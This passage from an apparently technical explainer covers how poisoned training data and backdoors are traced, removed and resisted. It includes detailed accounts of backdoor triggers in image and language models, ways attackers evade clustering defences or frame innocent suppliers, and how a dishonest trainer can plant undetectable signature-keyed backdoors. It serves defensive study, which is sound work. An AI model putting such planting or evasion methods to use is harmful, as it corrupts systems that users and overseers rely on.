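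Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping filters secret and dividing the work so that few employees know the whole system. They acknowledge that this slows people down and could make the filters worse. They also suggest planting known bad samples to check that the filters still catch them. This would reveal a broken or sabotaged filter, but it wouldn't show whether the filter can catch a new kind of poison.

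Some defences don't depend on secrecy. A developer can split the training data into 100 separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. One poisoned example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 70 models call a tomato ripe and 30 call it unripe, 19 poisoned examples can't change the result, however cleverly designed. But each model learns from only 1% of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many useful features appear in only a few examples, so these methods can guarantee protection against only a small amount of poison without losing too much accuracy.

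## Tracing a fault to its data and repairing the model

Suppose the tomato-sorting machine has run well for months when a packer notices that it labels unripe tomatoes as ripe whenever they carry a blue sticker. Nobody found anything wrong with the training set when it arrived. The packer's report makes the search easier because an investigator can now look for the photographs that caused this mistake, rather than for anything odd among all 100,000.

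Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output. The exact method would be to retrain the model without each example in turn, which takes 100,000 training runs. Gradients offer a shortcut. A training step of size η on example *z* moves the weights by −η∇*L*(*z*), so it changes the loss on the faulty answer *z*′ by about

$$\Delta L(z') \approx -\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(z)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z')$$

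If the gradients are (0.1, −0.4) for one photograph and (0.2, −0.5) for the faulty answer, their dot product is 0.22, and a training step of size 0.1 on that photograph lowers the faulty answer's loss by 0.022. A photograph with the gradient (0.3, 0.1) has a dot product of only 0.01, so it is much less likely to have caused the fault.

Influence functions are a more elaborate version that also estimates how the other examples would pull the weights back. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, tried one on a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor. Less than 69% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found less than 69% of the poisoned examples. Shan and colleagues suggest that it did badly because poisoned images work as a group and each one contributes very little. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

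### Clearing the innocent examples first

The method that Shan and colleagues propose treats the whole training set as suspect and clears it group by group:

1. For each training example, calculate the gradient that would make the model forget it, which here means giving every class the same probability.
2. Split the examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model to forget one cluster while keeping its answers on everything else.
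4. Show this copy the input that went wrong. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, clear that cluster.
5. Split the remaining suspects again, and stop when no cluster can be cleared.

The fourth step works because innocent examples tend to weaken the backdoor. In the CIFAR-10 test, the model's average loss on the attacker's answer was 0.09, which corresponds to about 91% confidence. Forgetting an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, or 98% confidence. Forgetting the poison raised the loss to 6.91, or 0.1% confidence.

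| Attack | Dataset | Flagged examples that were poisoned | Poison found | Minutes on one graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| Patch backdoor | ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Real eyeglasses as trigger | Faces | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Clean-label, one chosen image | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Clean-label, one chosen image | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
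| Clean-label backdoor | Malware | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

The poisoned pictures that the method missed had little effect. For the eyeglasses attack, leaving them out lowered the attack's success by 0.08 points, while leaving out the same number of randomly chosen poisoned pictures lowered it by 1.02 points.

An attacker who knows the method can try to make poison resemble clean data, but this also weakens the attack. In a face-recognition test, disguising the poison cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%, and 95.9% of the flagged examples were still poisoned. Adding harmless "helper" pictures to confuse the clustering hid the poison somewhat better, lowering that share from 99.8% to 94.1%, but the attack then worked only 21% of the time. This drop in the share is larger than the four-point maximum given in the paper's overview.

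### Tracing what a language model learned

The same method did poorly on models that complete program code. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, found that it missed 17% to 89% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack. Their own tool, CodeTracer, works without gradients, which developers of large models rarely keep. A language model first writes a structured description of the unsafe code a user reported. The tool then finds the 500 training files with the most similar code, and the language model judges whether each file does the same unsafe thing.

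CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poison across eight attacks and three kinds of vulnerability. One investigation took 47 seconds and cost $0.33. After the files it found were removed, the attacks worked at most 3% of the time.

In one test, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of 80,000 clean files, a false-positive rate that rounds to zero. But only 20 files were poisoned, so about two-thirds of the files it flagged were clean. That is acceptable for deleting files but not for accusing the people who wrote them. The method also depends on the poison resembling the fault, so it could not trace a trait that a model picked up from number sequences.

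*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of scoring training data for chat models. For each example, its own method, RepT, joins the model's internal representation at the end of the prompt to the gradient showing how that representation should change to start the answer. It then ranks the training examples by how similar they are to the faulty exchange. The comparison used a set of 5,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned, so guessing would be right 5% of the time.

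On a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, 99.9% of RepT's top 100 suspects were poisoned in the backdoor test, compared with 8.5% for LESS, the best of the older methods. Most of the others were close to guessing. A further test, on harmful training data, compared costs:

| Model and training | LESS: top 100 correct | LESS: hours | RepT: top 100 correct | RepT: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, LoRA | 85.1% | 0.56 | 99.9% | 0.37 |
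| 70 billion parameters, LoRA | 38.0% | 4.76 | 98.5% | 4.97 |
| 7 billion parameters, full fine-tuning | 28.3% | 140 | 99.8% | 0.43 |

These results are impressive, but the backdoor examples all shared one trigger and one kind of response, which makes them easier to find with a similarity search. A high similarity score also doesn't prove that an example caused the fault.

Attribution is much less reliable for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts, called rollouts. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) rewarded a small model for answering one nonsense word with another. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded rollouts had made the behaviour 15 to 35 points less common, while removing random rollouts had changed nothing. The rewarded rollouts therefore caused the behaviour, and a good attribution method should have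 identified them.

The standard methods identified the rollouts responsible for the behaviour four to five times as often as chance, but ranking the training steps by gradient size, without any reference to the behaviour, did about as well. Large gradients showed only which steps had changed the model at all. When Nautiyal compared individual rollouts, one method ranked the responsible one first 62% of the time in one test and 53% when the same model generated new rollouts, compared with 50% for guessing. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that an attribution method works on this kind of training. Gradients for the trigger word alone gave a more consistent signal, but the experiment covered only one trigger and one small model.

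### From a list of examples to a supplier

A list of guilty photographs shows what to delete, but not how they got in or whether more will follow. For that, the investigator has to join the list to the provenance records. Suppose a traceback flags 300 of the 100,000 tomato photographs:

| Supplier | Photographs | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm A | 50,000 | 4 | 0.008% |
| Farm B | 48,000 | 3 | 0.006% |
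| Farm C | 2,000 | 293 | 14.65% |

Farm C is the obvious suspect, and the seven photographs from the other farms are probably false alarms. The investigator should still group the list by annotator, date, camera and software version. If one contractor's account edited all 293 photographs after 4 May, someone may have stolen that account, and the farm may know nothing about it. The investigator should then check everything else the account touched, including photographs the traceback did not flag.

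Shan and colleagues warn that this works only if the records are accurate and hard to tamper with. They also describe a "false flag", in which an attacker crafts an error so that the traceback blames an innocent supplier. Gao and colleagues add that somebody could invent the error report. Both recommend that a person review the evidence before anyone acts on it.

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on data they keep private, so the investigator can't examine the training examples. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) instead describes how to trace a misclassified input to the participants who caused the error. This requires the organiser to store information about participants' updates during training.

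### Proving that the declared data was the only data

All this assumes the investigator has the real training set. A contractor could train on an extra, poisoned file and hand over a list that omits it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof-of-training-data" for any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a model.

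"Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data" proposes two main checks on a trainer's account of what data a model was trained on. In the first, the trainer commits to a random seed in advance, so that they can't pick a convenient one later. The second relies on temporary overfitting. A model's loss is slightly lower on examples it has just trained on than on similar examples it has not seen, and the difference fades as training continues. A verifier with copies of the model saved during training can therefore test whether it trained on a declared example at the declared time.

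This test catches substitution better than addition. If the contractor replaces a declared document with a poisoned one, the test can detect that the model never overfit to the declared document. But if the contractor trains on every declared document and adds 250 poisoned ones, all the declared documents pass. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) confirms this weakness experimentally.

Their own system, released in September 2026, keeps a record of the whole run:

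1. Before each training step, a program records a hash of the data and a short fingerprint of the weights.
2. After the step, it records the fingerprint of the new weights.
3. It signs the record and links it to the previous one, so that nobody can later remove or insert a step unnoticed.
4. An unpredictable draw selects about 1% of the steps. The program repeats each of these from its saved starting point, using only the declared code and data, and compares the results.
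5. The verifier checks the chain of records, the repeated steps and the fingerprint of the finished model.

Extra data changes the weights, so they no longer match what the declared data would have produced. The chance of catching this follows the same arithmetic as spot checks of records, if the draw selects each tampered step independently and repeating a step always exposes the tampering:

| Tampered steps | Chance of detection when the program repeats 1% |
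|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

In the experiments, the system almost always caught substituted, added and removed data when there was enough of it for a meaningful attack. But the researchers spread the tampering evenly over the training run. A trainer who managed to do it all in one step would usually escape detection, so a suspicious verifier should ask for more steps to be repeated.

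With the system, training a 2-billion-parameter model took at most 1.19 times as long and used 1.11 times as much memory. This overhead is small enough for many research models, but nobody has shown that the system works at the scale of the largest commercial ones. The fast version also relies on a disguised program on the trainer's own computer, and assumes that the trainer can't alter or imitate it. A version with stronger cryptographic proofs would avoid this assumption but run more slowly.

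A valid certificate from this system shows which data the trainer used, but it would be valid even if that data were poisoned. If somebody later identifies a poisoned document, the hashes show whether a model was trained on it. The hashes match exact sequences of tokens, so they would miss a paraphrase.

### Marks that owners plant on purpose

A dataset's owner usually can't demand a certificate from a company suspected of using the data without permission. But an owner who marked the dataset with harmless poison before releasing it can test the company's model for the poison's effect.

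*Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, ICLR 2025) does this for images. The dataset's owner creates secret "keys", which are images unlike anything in the dataset, and gives each a random label. The owner then slightly perturbs some ordinary training images, keeping their correct labels, so that a model trained on them will tend to give the keys their secret labels. The keys never appear in the dataset.

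To test a suspect model, the owner shows it the keys and counts how often the secret label is among its top answers. A model that never saw the dataset can match a random label only by luck. With *K* keys, *C* classes and the top *t* answers, the chance of at least *m* matches is

$$\sum_{j=m}^{K}\binom{K}{j}\left(\frac{t}{C}\right)^{j}\left(1-\frac{t}{C}\right)^{K-j}$$

With ten keys, 1,000 classes and the top ten answers, each key has a 1% chance of matching. Five or more matches would then occur by chance about once in 41 million tests. This limit on false accusations holds for any model that wasn't trained on the marked data, however its developer trained it, as long as the owner chose the labels at random and didn't change them after seeing the answers. Publishing a hash of the keys in advance would prove that the owner didn't change the labels. In tests on ImageNet, the marks identified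 models with high confidence without lowering their ordinary accuracy.

*Winter Soldier*, a later paper from the same group (ICLR 2026), applies the idea to text. The test works in much the same way, by checking whether the model has learned the owner's secret response. The probability that a model trained without the data would do as well was below 10⁻⁵⁵. A positive test is therefore strong evidence that a developer used the data, but a negative test may only mean that the developer first ran an ordinary quality filter, which removes the marked text.

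### Removing or relabelling the guilty examples

The obvious repair is to delete the examples that caused the fault and retrain the model. Training the existing model further on clean data takes less compute but is unreliable. The coding-agent backdoor, for example, survived three stages of clean training.

How well deletion works depends on the quality of the list. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture made a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They then removed 6,000 examples by several methods and retrained:

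| How they chose what to remove | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence function | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Similarity of internal activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Record of each example's source | 6,000 | 0% |

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The judge did as well as the source record here, but risky financial advice is easy for a reader to recognise.

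Relabelling can do more than deletion when the labels themselves are wrong. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) investigates a fault that nobody had planted. After preference training, the open model OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire, an interpretability company, measured how the model's activations differed between its new answers and its old refusals. The researchers then looked for preference pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers differed in the same way, and tried three repairs:

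| Repair | Reduction in harmful answers | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 most suspect pairs, out of 378,000 | 63% | None found on three tests |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | Slightly worse at mathematics |
| Delete the data from the worst four of the 20 models that wrote it | 84% | No loss in mathematics |

The last repair worked best, and it was possible only because the developers had recorded which model wrote each answer. Once the probe existed, ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language-model judge. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that simple probes can compete with a more complex attribution method while running 20 times faster.

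Many faults can't be traced to a small set of training examples. When Rosser and Lee tried to remove everyday habits from a model, such as arguing both sides or telling users that their feelings are valid, deleting the 10% of examples most suspected of causing a habit generally worked no better than deleting 10% at random. Even stripping all the bold formatting from the training data didn't reduce how often the model used it. A model they trained only on coding problems picked up many of the same habits. They suspect it had already learned them as part of an assistant persona, which almost any later training could bring out. Refusing harmful requests was the main exception. Their experiments used a small sample of the data and a low-compute form of fine-tuning, so full training might give different results.

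### Training so that the poison matters less

If nobody can reliably list the poisoned examples, a developer can keep the suspect data and change how the model trains on it. Strong ordinary augmentation takes the least extra work. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2021) found that Mixup and CutMix greatly weakened backdoors and targeted attacks. But the same two methods barely helped in tests by Fowl and colleagues, who had poisoned every image.

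Simple compression can work better against that kind of poison. It often removes small perturbations while keeping the shapes in the picture. In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) converted images to greyscale or compressed them as JPEGs before training. Across 12 kinds of availability poison, this restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 81.73% on average.

Adversarial training, which brought Fowl and colleagues' poisoned model back to 83%, comes with a mathematical argument. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, showed that it limits the harm from small perturbations. If a poisoner moved each original *x* to *x̂* by at most ε and left the labels correct, then

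$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta,x,y)\right]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\hat x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The right side is the loss that adversarial training tries to reduce. It can't be smaller than the loss on the original data, because the changes it covers include the one that undoes the poison. If a vendor lowered a tomato's reading from 0.50 to 0.47, adversarial training with a budget of 0.03 covers every value from 0.44 to 0.50, including the original.

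The argument doesn't cover flipped labels, or a trigger patch that turns black pixels white, because the patch changes pixels by far more than the budget. It also helps only if training can make the right side small. In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) designed an attack to prevent this. They used an adversarially trained model to craft perturbations that moved each image's features away from the centre of its own class, or towards the centre of another. The classes then overlap in the robust features that adversarial training relies on. With budgets of 8/255 for both the poison and the training, this "entangled features" attack lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 13.31 points, about seven times the drop from earlier attacks and about the same as discarding 83% of the training data.

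*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a stability attack, which targets a model's robustness. The poisoner strengthens fragile features that already match the label, so that adversarial training no longer stops the model from relying on them.

Suppose a texture feature is +1 for dogs, and a perturbation within the budget can shift it by 1.5:

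| | Texture during training | Worst case during training | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, normal budget | 1.0 | −0.5 | Texture is unreliable |
| Poisoned data, normal budget | 2.5 | 1.0 | Texture always indicates a dog |
| Poisoned data, double budget | 2.5 | −0.5 | Texture is unreliable |

The model in the second row classifies clean dogs correctly, so an accuracy test doesn't reveal the fault. But an attacker can later make it misclassify a clean dog by shifting the dog's texture from 1.0 to −0.5. Doubling the perturbation budget in training fixes this, because it covers both the poisoner's change and the later attacker's. For poison at 8/255, that means training at 16/255, which usually reduces accuracy more and makes a perturbation more likely to change the correct label.

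### What a dishonest trainer can hide

When the trainer can't be trusted, inspecting the finished model may not help. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for two situations under standard cryptographic assumptions.

In the first, the buyer can only query the model. The trainer adds a hidden check for whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives whatever answer the trainer wants. Only the holder of the private key can make such an input, so no feasible amount of testing will find one.

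In the second construction, the buyer can read all the weights. It applies to a simpler kind of model, which computes random features of the input and then learns how to weigh them. The trainer uses honest data and the honest training algorithm, but secretly chooses the numbers that are supposed to be random. No efficient test can distinguish the result from an ordinary model.

Both proofs concern a trainer who controls the code or the randomness. A vendor or annotator who can only alter training examples has much less power, and the proofs don't show that poison in a dataset is undetectable. They also don't rule out checks on the training process. Using a seed that the trainer can't choose, as in the protocol by Choi and colleagues, would block the second construction, and repeating training steps with agreed code should expose a trainer who added the signature check during training. A buyer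 who receives only the finished weights can't use either method.
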